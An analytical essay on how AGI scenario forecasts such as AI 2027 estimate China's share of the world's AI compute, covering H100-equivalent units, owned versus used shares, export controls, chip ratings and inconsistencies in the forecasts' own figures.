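# Estimates of China's share of global AI compute in AGI scenario forecasts

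## What a share of the world's AI compute measures

AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train AI models and run them for users. Detailed scenarios of how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) might arrive tend to estimate China's percentage of the world's AI compute. AI 2027, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, puts it at about 12 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the supplement to a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race, uses data from the research institute Epoch AI and gets either 5 percent or 11.5 percent, depending on the unit. Scenarios include this figure because compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress, so it helps show how far apart the competitors are. It is also the input that outsiders can most easily count and governments can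 most easily restrict. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) points out that compute is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain, while algorithms and know-how leak. A share of compute also carries bargaining power because, Europe 2031 argues, foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a region that owns a meaningful part of the world's AI chips.

### The H100-equivalent

One current chip can do the work of ten or more weak ones, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. The H100 was the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024.

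The conversion needs a rating. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the compute supplement to AI 2027, uses total processing performance (TPP), the rating in US export rules. Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* (2026), an unsigned legal guide, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is the precision of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 1,000 × 16 gives 16,000, close to the 15,800 or so that follows from Nvidia's marketed specifications. Nvidia's B200, the next generation, performs about 2,500 trillion, so its TPP is about 40,000 and it counts as roughly 2.5 H100e. For a whole fleet:

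H100e = number of chips × TPP per chip ÷ 15,800

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines H100e slightly differently, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. It uses 16-bit operations for chips that lack an 8-bit mode. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, equal about 2.3 million H100e. Because TPP multiplies by the bit length, the two definitions give the same answer for any chip that does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, so readers can treat them as one unit for most purposes.

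ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, follows Epoch AI's method and lists both the number of chips China has obtained and their total in H100e. Dividing one by the other gives the worth of each chip:

| Chip | H100e per chip |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 1.00 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.32 |
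| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 |
| Alibaba T-Head chips | 0.15 |
| Baidu Kunlunxin chips | 0.13 |

The roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese firms bought provide only about 224,000 H100e, less than half the compute of 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. A headline about "a million chips" for China could mean anything from 130,000 to a million H100e.

### Owned, used, or held by one project

Even with an agreed unit, forecasters must decide whose chips to count. In an invented example, the world has 1,000,000 H100e. Chinese companies own 60,000 of them and rent another 40,000 from an American cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. Of these 100,000, the largest Chinese AI lab has 20,000 for its own models, and the rest serve shopping sites, video recommendations and smaller labs.

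| What the analyst counts | H100e | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese firms own | 60,000 | 6% |
| Chips that Chinese firms use | 100,000 | 10% |
| Chips that the largest Chinese project commands | 20,000 | 2% |

All three percentages are correct. If Beijing ordered every Chinese company to hand its capacity, including rented chips, to one national project, the project share would rise from 2 percent to 10 percent without anyone making or buying a chip. This matters for reading AI 2027, in which China does something similar.

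Real estimates differ in the same way. Dean estimates that at the end of 2024, China's four big technology companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) owned 9 percent of the world's AI compute, China used 14 percent, and Chinese AGI development got 3 percent. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks ownership and explicitly not usage. The difference is large for American firms too, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Mixing the two kinds of figure counts rented chips twice, because the 40,000 in Malaysia belong to both the American share of owned compute and the Chinese share of used compute.

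Other datasets count compute by location. The *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) dataset sorts large AI clusters by the country they are in, but notes that location does not show who uses them, because many are open to remote customers. A newer Epoch AI tool, described on the organization's *AI chips* page, uses customs records and estimates that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China, including Chinese-made chips. When compute is counted by location, China's share excludes the Malaysian chips in the example, whoever rents them.

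I think a scenario about who builds AGI first should state the project share explicitly, even though it is the hardest of the three shares to observe.

 The owned share is the easiest, because companies report what they buy and sell.

### Stock and flow

A share can describe all the chips installed at some date (the stock) or the chips added during a year (the flow). In most industries the two sit close together. In AI compute they can come apart within months, because each year's output is larger than everything that existed before it. Dean's forecast of world totals, from April 2025, shows the scale:

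| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced in the year (H100e) | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Installed at year's end (H100e) | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

Suppose China held 10 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, or 1.8 million H100e, and then obtained only 3 percent of the 2026 output, another 750,000. It would finish 2026 with 2.55 million of the world's 40 million, a little over 6 percent. Its share would have fallen by more than a third in a year, even though it owned more chips than ever. A percentage without a date is therefore close to useless, and a forecast of China's share in 2027 depends mostly on how much compute China is expected to acquire in 2026 and 2027.

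Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, but because of the same growth, the missing years would add little to today's total. Recent chips are a bigger problem, because the data count a chip as sold on delivery, and it may take additional time to come online in a data center.

### Which chips are good enough to count

Dean counts a chip only if its TPP is at least 4,000 and its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) is at least 4. The H100 has a TPP of 15,800 and a performance density of 19.4, so a chip needs at least about a quarter of the H100's TPP and about a fifth of its performance density to count.

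That cut-off matters, at least for China. An H20, at 0.15 H100e, has a TPP of about 2,400, so a literal reading excludes it, along with the Alibaba and Baidu chips in the table above and those of most smaller Chinese designers. By ChinaTalk's figures, the chips below the cut-off total roughly 380,000 H100e, about a fifth of the roughly 1.8 million that ChinaTalk locates inside China. Epoch AI does count the H20, but its sales data cover only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Chinese designers other than Huawei account for about 200,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's tally, or 1% of a world stock of 20 million.

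Even among chips that everyone counts, equal H100e totals may not be equally useful. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. "Nvidiana" has about 300,000 top-end chips, tightly connected in a few data centers that can train one very large model, plus 600,000 H100-class chips and some older ones. "Huaweiopolis" reaches the same total with many weak chips, but still has disadvantages. The ratings themselves are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* shows Huawei overtaking Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, but only in rated operations per second, which may not reflect real performance. If Huawei's chips fall short of their specifications, every H100e figure for China is somewhat too high.

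### Which rating

TPP and 8-bit operations both measure arithmetic speed, which is what limits training. Running a finished model (inference) depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to satisfy US rules but gave it fast memory, and *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), rates it about 20 percent faster than an H100 at inference. A million H20s therefore count as 150,000 H100e by arithmetic but do the inference work of roughly 1.2 million H100s, eight times as many.

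When Dean estimates how many AI agents a company could run, he therefore uses a different unit, the H100-bandwidth-equivalent, set at 3.6 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 counts as 1.3 of these but only 1.0 H100e because, as IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* explains, it is essentially an H100 with more memory. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. So a country's share of inference capacity can change while its H100e share stays the same.

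Electric power is the other common yardstick, since data center operators announce their projects in megawatts and gigawatts. It flatters whoever has the less efficient chips. If China has a fraction *s* of the world's H100e, and its hardware draws *r* times as much power per H100e as everyone else's, its share of the power is

*rs* ÷ (*rs* + 1 − *s*)

With *s* at 5 percent, *r* has to be about 2.5 to produce the 11.5 percent that Europe 2031 reports in gigawatts. That is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry is for a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend chips and gets 81,000 H100e from 170 megawatts. This is 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with Dean's 2025 world average of 0.75. In the invented example, an *r* of 2.5 would mean that China's owned share of 6 percent uses about 14 percent of the power.

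Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts because policymakers plan electricity grids in gigawatts and because the US and Europe run the same hardware, which makes the comparison between those two sound. But using gigawatts instead of H100e more than doubles China's share, and the difference mostly reflects electricity use.

### Four channels

Chinese firms get AI compute by buying foreign chips legally, buying smuggled chips, buying chips made by Chinese companies, and renting time on chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's central estimates are about 460,000 H100e from legal purchases, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from domestic makers and just over a million from renting. The total, 2.8 million, is 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk takes as the world stock. Without the rented chips, the share is 9 percent.

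Legal chip sales are better documented than smuggling or cloud use. They appear in the accounts of public companies such as Nvidia and AMD, while smugglers publish no records and cloud companies do not disclose how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. Estimates also vary with what they include. For example, Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers chips that physically enter China, but not Chinese customers' use of cloud computing abroad, which US rules generally permit.

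### The export controls of 2022 to 2024

US export controls explain the sizes of the four channels. The US restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China as early as 2019, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The 2022 limits combined arithmetic speed with the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the A800 and H800, which kept almost all of their arithmetic speed (an H800 still counts as one H100e). A year later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap with simpler limits and extended the licensing rules to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. According to Compute Law Blog, a chip needs a license under those limits if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is lower but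 its performance density is high enough. One of the lower tiers begins at a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia responded with the H20, rated just under that threshold. In December 2024 the Bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that every leading AI chip needs and that China makes only in small volume. This limited Chinese chipmakers as well as Chinese buyers.

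## How AI 2027 arrived at about 12 percent for China

The 12 percent appears in the part of AI 2027 set in mid-2026. In the story, China has kept that share by smuggling chips, buying older ones and making its own, which are about three years behind the frontier. In the scenario's compute supplement, Dean estimates the world's AI compute, then the part that big Chinese firms own, then the part that China uses. A footnote to the scenario instead adds up the chips that reach China through each channel. Both estimates come out near 12 percent, but they count slightly different things, and redoing the sums gives different answers at several steps.

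### The world stock

Dean bases his estimate of the world total on Nvidia's shipments. He estimates that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023 and had about 60 percent of the market, with Google's own chips making up most of the rest, which implies world production of about 2 million. For 2024, he estimates 3 million for Nvidia and 2 million for everyone else. As a check, he divides Nvidia's chip revenue (about $100 billion) by his guess at world spending on AI chips (about $180 billion), which gives Nvidia a 56 percent share. Another 2 million H100e or so predate 2023. Assuming that chips stay in use for roughly four years, he estimates a world stock of 4 million H100e at the end of 2023 and 8.5 million at the end of 2024.

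To go forward from there, he multiplies two growth rates:

- **Chip efficiency grows 1.35x a year.** This is performance per unit of chip area, and the rate is Epoch AI's historical trend. Dean checks it against Nvidia's plans. He expects the standard chip of 2027 (Nvidia's Rubin) to do 6 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, six times the H100's rate, on about 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5x gain per unit of area in three years, and 1.35 cubed is 2.46.
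- **Chip output grows 1.65x a year.** The unit here is an H100-sized piece of silicon. Dean finds two bottlenecks: high-bandwidth memory, where South Korea's SK Hynix leads, and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates. He expects capacity in each to double every year, then divides by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. He doesn't expect silicon wafers to run short before 2028, since AI chips took up at most 3 percent of TSMC's most advanced lines in 2023.

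The product is 2.23, which he rounds to 2.25x a year. Multiplying the two components for each year also gives his production figures, except that he lists 25 million for 2026:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon output (H100-sized chips) | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Product (H100e) | 5.0M | 11.0M | 26.2M | 60.0M |
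| World stock at year's end (H100e) | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

The 2.4 for 2027 is above the trend of about 2.2 because Dean expects AI companies to have automated part of chip design by then. The world total for 2027 therefore depends slightly on the scenario's own premise. On trend, production would be 55 million and the stock about 95 million, which would raise China's share by roughly half a percentage point for the same number of Chinese chips.

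This model barely accounts for Chinese chipmakers. The growth rates come from TSMC and SK Hynix, and Dean assumes that the rest of the market follows similar trends. In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of a Huawei server system, the opening poster calls this omission unjustifiable. A reply from the forecasters' side says they did predict China's domestic production, smuggling and legal purchases, and found that China would still be far behind in 2027. Both are right, because those predictions went into the count of chips in China but not into the world model. The omission has little effect on China's share, since adding every Huawei chip that the scenario assumes for the year to mid-2026 would make the world stock 3 percent larger and lower China's share by 0.3 percentage points.

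### From what China owns to what China uses

Dean estimates that China's four big technology companies owned 9 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 765,000 H100e, at the end of 2024. He expects them to own 8 percent, or 8 million H100e, at the end of 2027. The share falls in his forecast because export controls make chips marginally harder to get, but it falls only slightly because he expects poor enforcement to continue and China's domestic production to grow.

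Those four companies are not all of China. Dean's categories cover every owner in the world, but they include no entry for other Chinese companies, state data centers or startups. Those owners therefore fall into "rest of the world", together with Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states. A lot of the compute in that category is in Malaysia and Singapore, and he thinks Chinese firms probably rent it or smuggle it home. His solution is to count half of the category as Chinese use:

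China's used share = Big Four share + ½ × "rest of the world" share

For late 2024 this gives 9 + ½ × 9 = 13.5 percent, which he reports as 14.

The one-half share is a judgment call, and the only support he offers is the concentration of chips in those two countries. If China used a quarter of the category, its overall share would be 11.3 percent, and with three quarters it would be 15.8 percent. The rule also leaves out Chinese customers of American cloud companies, whose chips are counted under Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle wherever the data centers are. The 14 percent could therefore be too high if China uses less than half of the category, or too low because Chinese firms also rent from American owners.

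For 2027, the same rule gives 10.5 percent (8 + ½ × 5), because Dean expects the "rest of the world" share to fall to 5 percent. He writes that China's share stays at around 13 percent, which would require China to use every chip in the "rest of the world" category, including those owned by European, Japanese and Gulf companies. Perhaps he expects Chinese firms to rent a growing part of the world's chips, but he doesn't mention this.

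I think the mismatch more likely comes from changing some inputs without updating all of the text than from a hidden assumption, because Dean's numbers for American companies have the same problem. He has xAI owning 9 percent of the world's compute in 2027 and using 12 percent, but he also says it uses exactly what it owns. He gives Meta 9 percent, but also 7.5 million H100e, which is 7.5 percent of the 100 million world total.

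The AI Futures Project's figures also vary across its other statements. *Why America Wins*, a follow-up responding to readers who thought the scenario underrated China, estimates that in 2024 the US had 75 percent of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. The group expects those shares to hold through 2027.

| Where the figure appears | What it describes | China's share |
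|---|---|---|
| Dean, ownership | Big Four, end of 2024 | 9% |
| Dean, ownership | Big Four, end of 2027 | 8% |
| Dean, use | All Chinese use, end of 2024 | 14% |
| Dean, use | All Chinese use, end of 2027 | 13% |
| Dean, summary | China, roughly constant to 2027 | 12% |
| AI 2027 | China, mid-2026 | 12% |
| AI 2027 | China, August 2027 | 10% |
| AI Futures Project | China, 2024 to 2027 | 15% |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The group cites a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, sorted by location, to support its 15 percent estimate, while Dean's 14 percent includes machines in other countries.

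### Footnote 35

The bottom-up count is in footnote 35 of AI 2027, which hangs on the sentence with the 12 percent. It starts with 1.5 million H100e in China in mid-2025 and ends with 3 million a year later. The 1.5 million in between comes from three channels:

| Channel, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Chips | H100e | Implied H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 | 7.5 |
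| Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 2,000,000 | 800,000 | 0.4 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 or B20 | about 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | |

Turning this into a share takes a world total for the middle of each year, and Dean gives only year-end figures. Since his stock grows by a similar factor every year, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean of the two year-ends:

Mid-2025: √(8.5 × 18) = 12.4 million, and 1.5 ÷ 12.4 = 12.1%

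Mid-2026: √(18 × 40) = 26.8 million, and 3 ÷ 26.8 = 11.2%

The same interpolation gives 10.2 million for March 2025, where Dean has 10 million, so it probably comes close to his own curve. (Drawing straight lines between the year-ends gives 11.3 and 10.3 percent instead.)

The footnote's figures give China a share of about 11 percent at the end of June 2026, slightly below the 12 percent in the text. The gap is minor because the scenario dates the passage only to "mid 2026", and a month earlier the interpolated world stock is 25 million and China's share is exactly 12 percent. The fall in China's share over the footnote's year is more informative. It happens because China's compute doubles while the world's grows about 2.2-fold.

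Half of the 3 million is the starting figure, which has no breakdown. It is at least compatible with Dean's use estimate, since 14 percent of 8.5 million is 1.2 million at the end of 2024, and another 300,000 in six months is plausible. Later evidence also gives the path some support. On that path, China would have had about 2.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, halfway through the footnote's year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million.

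The footnote, however, covers only compute *in China*, while the supplement's estimate, Dean's 13 to 14 percent, also includes some of the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. If the footnote is right about the chips inside the country, China's used share in mid-2026 should be higher than 11 or 12 percent, by however much Chinese firms rent. The two results therefore support each other less than their closeness suggests.

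### Do the chip ratings hold up?

The implied ratings in the last column of the table can be compared with the chips' specifications, and none of the three matches cleanly.

The estimate of 450,000 H100e for 60,000 GB300s looks too high. The GB300 is an Nvidia "superchip" that joins one general-purpose processor to two AI processors. Nvidia rates each AI processor at 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, against 2 quadrillion for the H100. That makes 2.5 H100e per AI processor and 5 per superchip, so 60,000 superchips would supply 300,000 H100e.

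The extra 50 percent probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format for running finished models. In that format, each processor reaches 15 quadrillion operations per second. The TPP formula then gives 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, or 3.75 times an H100, so two processors make 7.5. Alternatively, the forecasters may have relied on early reporting. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2024) wrote in *Nvidia's Christmas Present* that the new processor would deliver 50 percent more operations per second than the B200, without limiting this to one precision. Since Dean counts a B200 as 2.5 H100e, this also gives 2 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 7.5. Nvidia later told Tom's Hardware that the 1.5x gain was in 4-bit compute (*Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*).

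A value of 7.5 is defensible for a particular kind of inference, but 5 is better here because the H100e is meant to reflect training performance.

**The Ascend 910C's rating looks too low.** Rating Huawei's chip at 0.4 of an H100 gives it about half the computing power that other sources do. ChinaTalk's tally implies 0.77. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* says the B200 has about three times the 910C's computing power, which implies about 0.83. A participant in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* equates 1.1 million 910Cs with about 350,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or 0.8 each. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, which is below its rated performance but still above 0.4.

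The footnote contains no explanation for the 0.4. There are a few candidates:

- The forecasters may have used a rating close to that of the older 910B, which Epoch AI puts at about a third of an H100.
- They may have applied a steep discount for weak software and unreliable hardware. They don't mention one, and they apply no discount to the other chips.
- They may have counted dies instead of finished chips. A 910C consists of two processor dies, each worth about 0.4 H100e, so 2 million dies would make 1 million chips and supply 800,000 H100e.

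The last of these best fits both the numbers and the estimate in the CloudMatrix discussion that Huawei had parts for about 1.1 million chips in total. But it remains a guess, and the footnote plainly refers to 2 million 910Cs. At ChinaTalk's rating, those would supply 1.54 million H100e, more than the footnote's three channels combined.

If all one million legal imports were H20s, at 0.15 H100e each, they would supply 150,000 H100e. The footnote's figure is 250,000, which implies that some of the imports are more powerful chips. The footnote mentions the B20 as a possibility. If half of the imports were H20s, the other half would have to average 0.35 H100e.

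Replacing the ratings while keeping the number of chips gives this:

| | AI 2027's ratings | 8-bit ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 GB300s | 450,000 | 300,000 |
| 2,000,000 Ascend 910Cs | 800,000 | 1,540,000 |
| 1,000,000 legal imports, all H20s | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Added in the year | 1,500,000 | 1,990,000 |
| China's total in mid-2026 | 3,000,000 | 3,490,000 |
| Share of 26.8 million | 11.2% | 13.0% |

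If the 910C is rated at DeepSeek's figure of 60 percent, the total is 3.15 million and China's share is 11.8 percent. If Huawei made only 1 million finished chips, the share would be 10.1 percent even at the full rating. The errors in the chip ratings partly cancel, and nearly all of the remaining error depends on the 910C.

### The H20 and the forecast's own threshold

The H20 falls short of the 4,000 TPP that Dean's supplement requires, so it shouldn't be in the footnote. Even the footnote's average of 0.25 H100e per legal import corresponds to a TPP of 3,950, just below that threshold.

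Leaving out the whole legal category would reduce China's mid-2026 total to 2.75 million and its share to 10.3 percent. The share could fall further, because the footnote's starting figure of 1.5 million may also include H20s that Chinese firms had bought by mid-2025.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes a US rule that capped the chips each of a large group of countries could import but similarly left out weaker chips such as the H20. Each country's cap was a TPP of 790 million, which Rhodium converts to roughly 50,000 H100s, using the same 15,800 TPP per H100 as Dean.

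Still, I would keep the H20s at 0.15 each and accept that the definition is a bit loose, because they are worth more in inference than their rating suggests. Deleting them would change the result by at most about one point.

### What the scenario implies for 2027

China's total compute in 2027 follows from two more footnotes in AI 2027. Both describe the Centralized Development Zone, the single secured site where the scenario has China gather its chips. In February 2027 the site holds 2 million H100e, which is 40 percent of the country's compute, so the country has 5 million. In August the site holds 5 million, which is 60 percent, so the country has 8.3 million.

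| Date | China's total | World stock, interpolated | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 1.5M | 12.4M | 12.1% |
| Mid-2026 | 3.0M | 26.8M | 11.2% |
| February 2027 | 5.0M | 44.9M | 11.1% |
| August 2027 | 8.3M | 70.9M | 11.8% |

On these numbers, China's share stays between 11 and 12 percent. But the main text of AI 2027 gives 10 percent for August 2027, which looks like a decline from 12 percent the year before.

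I suspect that the decline from 12 to 10 percent is an artifact. For August 2027, AI 2027 gives 10 percent as the share of both China as a whole and DeepCent, the fictional company that leads the Chinese effort, and compares it with the 20 percent held by OpenBrain, the leading American company. According to the footnotes, DeepCent uses the 60 percent of national compute inside the Centralized Development Zone plus another 15 percent outside it. That is 75 percent of China's 11.8 percent share, or about 9 percent of the world's compute. The AI Futures Project's follow-up likewise has a single national effort using 10 percent of world compute, out of a total Chinese share of 15 percent. So the 10 percent may be the project's share, which the scenario also applies to the whole country. If so, the difference between 12 and 10 percent doesn't show whether China is losing ground.

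A bigger problem is that AI 2027 doesn't break down where most of these chips come from. Footnote 35 lists the sources of 1.5 million H100e in a year, but there is no such list for the 5.3 million more that China adds between mid-2026 and August 2027. In the footnote for February 2027, AI 2027 explains the growth only as being in line with the trend in global production. It assumes that China's total grows with the world's, which keeps China's share constant.

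China would have to add even more compute to reach Dean's 13 percent. That share means 13 million H100e at the end of 2027, up from about 4.6 million a year earlier if one interpolates between the footnotes. The increase of 8.4 million equals about 11 million Ascend 910Cs at ChinaTalk's rating. Dean's own rule gives 10.5 percent, which would still require adding about 6 million H100e, four times the footnote's figure for the year to mid-2026. Better Chinese chips and more renting would cover some of this, but the AI Futures Project does not show how much.

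### A cross-check from spending

*Why America Wins* also contains the ingredients for an estimate that doesn't depend on counting chips. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese companies are spending about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones, according to public reports, and tentatively estimates that the export controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for them. American companies would then acquire 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much compute. If the rest of the world gets 10 percent of new compute, as in the group's breakdown of the stock, China gets

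(100 − 10) ÷ (1 + 6.4) = 12.2%

The 12 percent is China's share of newly added compute, and it is below the 15 percent of total compute that the group expects China to keep. If China's share of new compute stayed at 12 percent, its share of the total would fall from 15 percent toward 12 percent fairly quickly.

The result depends heavily on the cost penalty. In the CloudMatrix discussion, the forecasters' side replied with different numbers. They put Huawei's system at about half the cost-efficiency of what American companies can buy, and said those companies invest four to five times as much. If all Chinese compute cost that much, the American advantage would be eight- to tenfold, and China's share of new compute would be between 8 and 10 percent. Since Chinese firms also get Nvidia chips, the true penalty is presumably less than twofold.

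### Two values for China's AGI work

Dean contradicts himself on how much of China's compute goes to developing AGI. For late 2024 he uses 20 percent, which, multiplied by China's 14 percent share of world compute, gives 2.8 percent, rounded to 3. For 2027 he writes that China will dedicate 90 percent "as opposed to 40%", and that its AGI share will therefore rise from 2 percent to 12.

The end point is fine, since 90 percent of 13 is 11.7. But 40 percent of 14 would put the starting point at 5.6 percent of world compute, not 2 or 3. Only the 20 percent figure fits the rest of his estimate, so the 40 is probably left over from an earlier draft.

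None of this affects China's total share, but it does affect how drastic the scenario's centralization is. Going from 3 percent to 12 means the Chinese AGI effort quadruples its share of the world's compute in three years. Starting from 5.6 percent, it only has to roughly double its share, which is much less demanding for Beijing. If China's total in 2027 is 10.5 percent instead of 13, the effort's final share also drops, to about 9.5 percent.

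### Which discrepancies matter

Dean calls his forecasts of chip production and of who gets the chips "uncertain but informed", and adds that the forecast of who gets them is based on limited public information. He considers both fairly independent of the scenario's story, unlike his forecasts of how AI companies will use their compute, one of which he calls a best guess.

For mid-2026 the label seems about right. The GB300 rating, the H20s and the choice of interpolation each move China's share by a percentage point or less, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of smuggled chips. The 910C has a larger effect, since the share changes by almost three points depending on whether 2 million of them supply 800,000 or 1.5 million H100e. The forecast for 2026 therefore depends mainly on how many chips Huawei makes and how good they are.

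The label is too generous for 2027. The gap between 13 and 10.5 percent is 2.5 million H100e, nearly as much as all of China's compute in mid-2026, according to the footnote. It also changes the comparison that matters in the scenario: with 13 percent, a fully centralized China has about two thirds as much compute as an American leader with 20 percent, and with 10.5 percent it has about half. The lower number follows from Dean's stated method and agrees better with the scenario's own footnotes, so I would use it.

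## The case that China keeps a tenth or more

The case that China keeps a double-digit share comes mainly from the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an essay mostly about why China would lose a race to AGI. The group expects the 2024 split of advanced chips (75 percent in the US, 15 percent in China and 10 percent elsewhere) to hold through 2027. It assumes that China keeps smuggling chips about as successfully as it does now while its own chip production grows. If China held a constant 15 percent of Dean's world totals, its compute would grow from 1.3 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 15 million at the end of 2027.

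That is a lot of chips, but to get them China only has to keep acquiring the same share of a stock that grows nearly twelvefold in three years. Chinese chips can stay years behind Nvidia's, as long as Chinese companies spend enough to make up for worse hardware at higher prices.

### What Chinese companies would have to spend

The spending cross-check gave China 12.2 percent of new compute, on the assumption that Chinese companies spend a quarter as much as American ones and pay 60 percent more for compute. With a tenth still going to the rest of the world, other inputs give:

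| Cost of compute in China | US firms spend 3x as much | 4x | 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the US | 22.5% | 18.0% | 15.0% |
| 1.6 times as high | 15.5% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| Twice as high | 12.9% | 10.0% | 8.2% |

To hold 15 percent, Chinese companies would have to spend about a third as much as American ones. Ten percent is a much safer estimate. China would still get a tenth of each year's new compute if its spending fell to a fifth of American spending or if its compute came to cost twice as much as America's, but not if both happened.

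The twofold cost is plausible. The group notes that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 server system needs about twice the wafer and memory area of Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance, even with Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory. It expects the gap to widen if Huawei has to rely on the Chinese suppliers SMIC for wafers and CXMT for memory.

Government money supports demand for Chinese chips. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports that more than 30 Chinese cities are developing these centers and that some provinces subsidize up to half the electricity cost of large facilities that use domestic chips. New guidelines also require data centers with government support to use only domestic chips, even if that means replacing foreign ones in projects already under way. These buyers will keep ordering Chinese chips even when Nvidia's would be a better deal.

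China's share also depends on how well the US enforces its export controls. The AI Futures Project counts poor enforcement among the assumptions that favor China, and expects the US lead to widen if enforcement improves. It thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s under mediocre enforcement. Strict enforcement that also covers key equipment could delay this to the late 2030s. China would therefore still need some smuggled chips and wafers in 2027 to keep its 15 percent share.

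### The count of 500 supercomputers

The essay cites one outside check on its split, the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues. They searched company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and other public sources, and found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones. Each system had to occupy a single campus, contain chips suited to AI training, and reach at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer of its time. As of March 2025, the US had 75 percent of the dataset's total 16-bit performance and China had 15 percent.

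They also give the totals in H100e, and there China does worse:

| March 2025 | 16-bit operations per second | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 110,000 |
| European Union | 0.56 × 10²⁰ | 50,000 |
| US lead over China | 4.8x | 7.7x |

Measured in H100 equivalents, China's share is between 10 and 11 percent. The AI Futures Project's claim that America has "five times the compute" matches only the 16-bit column.

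The columns differ because of how the chips handle low-precision arithmetic. For the H100e figure, Pilz and colleagues divide each chip's speed in the lowest precision it supports by the H100's 8-bit speed. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a chip that gains no speed at 8 bits counts for half as many H100s as it would in a 16-bit comparison. Judging from the totals, the American machines run about 87 percent faster at 8 bits than at 16, and the Chinese ones only about 16 percent faster. Most of the Chinese capacity must therefore come from chips that gain little or no speed at 8 bits. These may include the chips in Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese machine with more than 100,000 processors. Pilz and colleagues weren't sure whether to count these as AI chips, since they serve mainly as general-purpose processors.

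A chip without a fast 8-bit mode loses nothing under TPP, so the same machines would give China a share of about 15 percent. The choice of unit alone changes the estimate by four or five percentage points. The 8-bit figure probably describes China's position better, because chips that can't use low precision are old.

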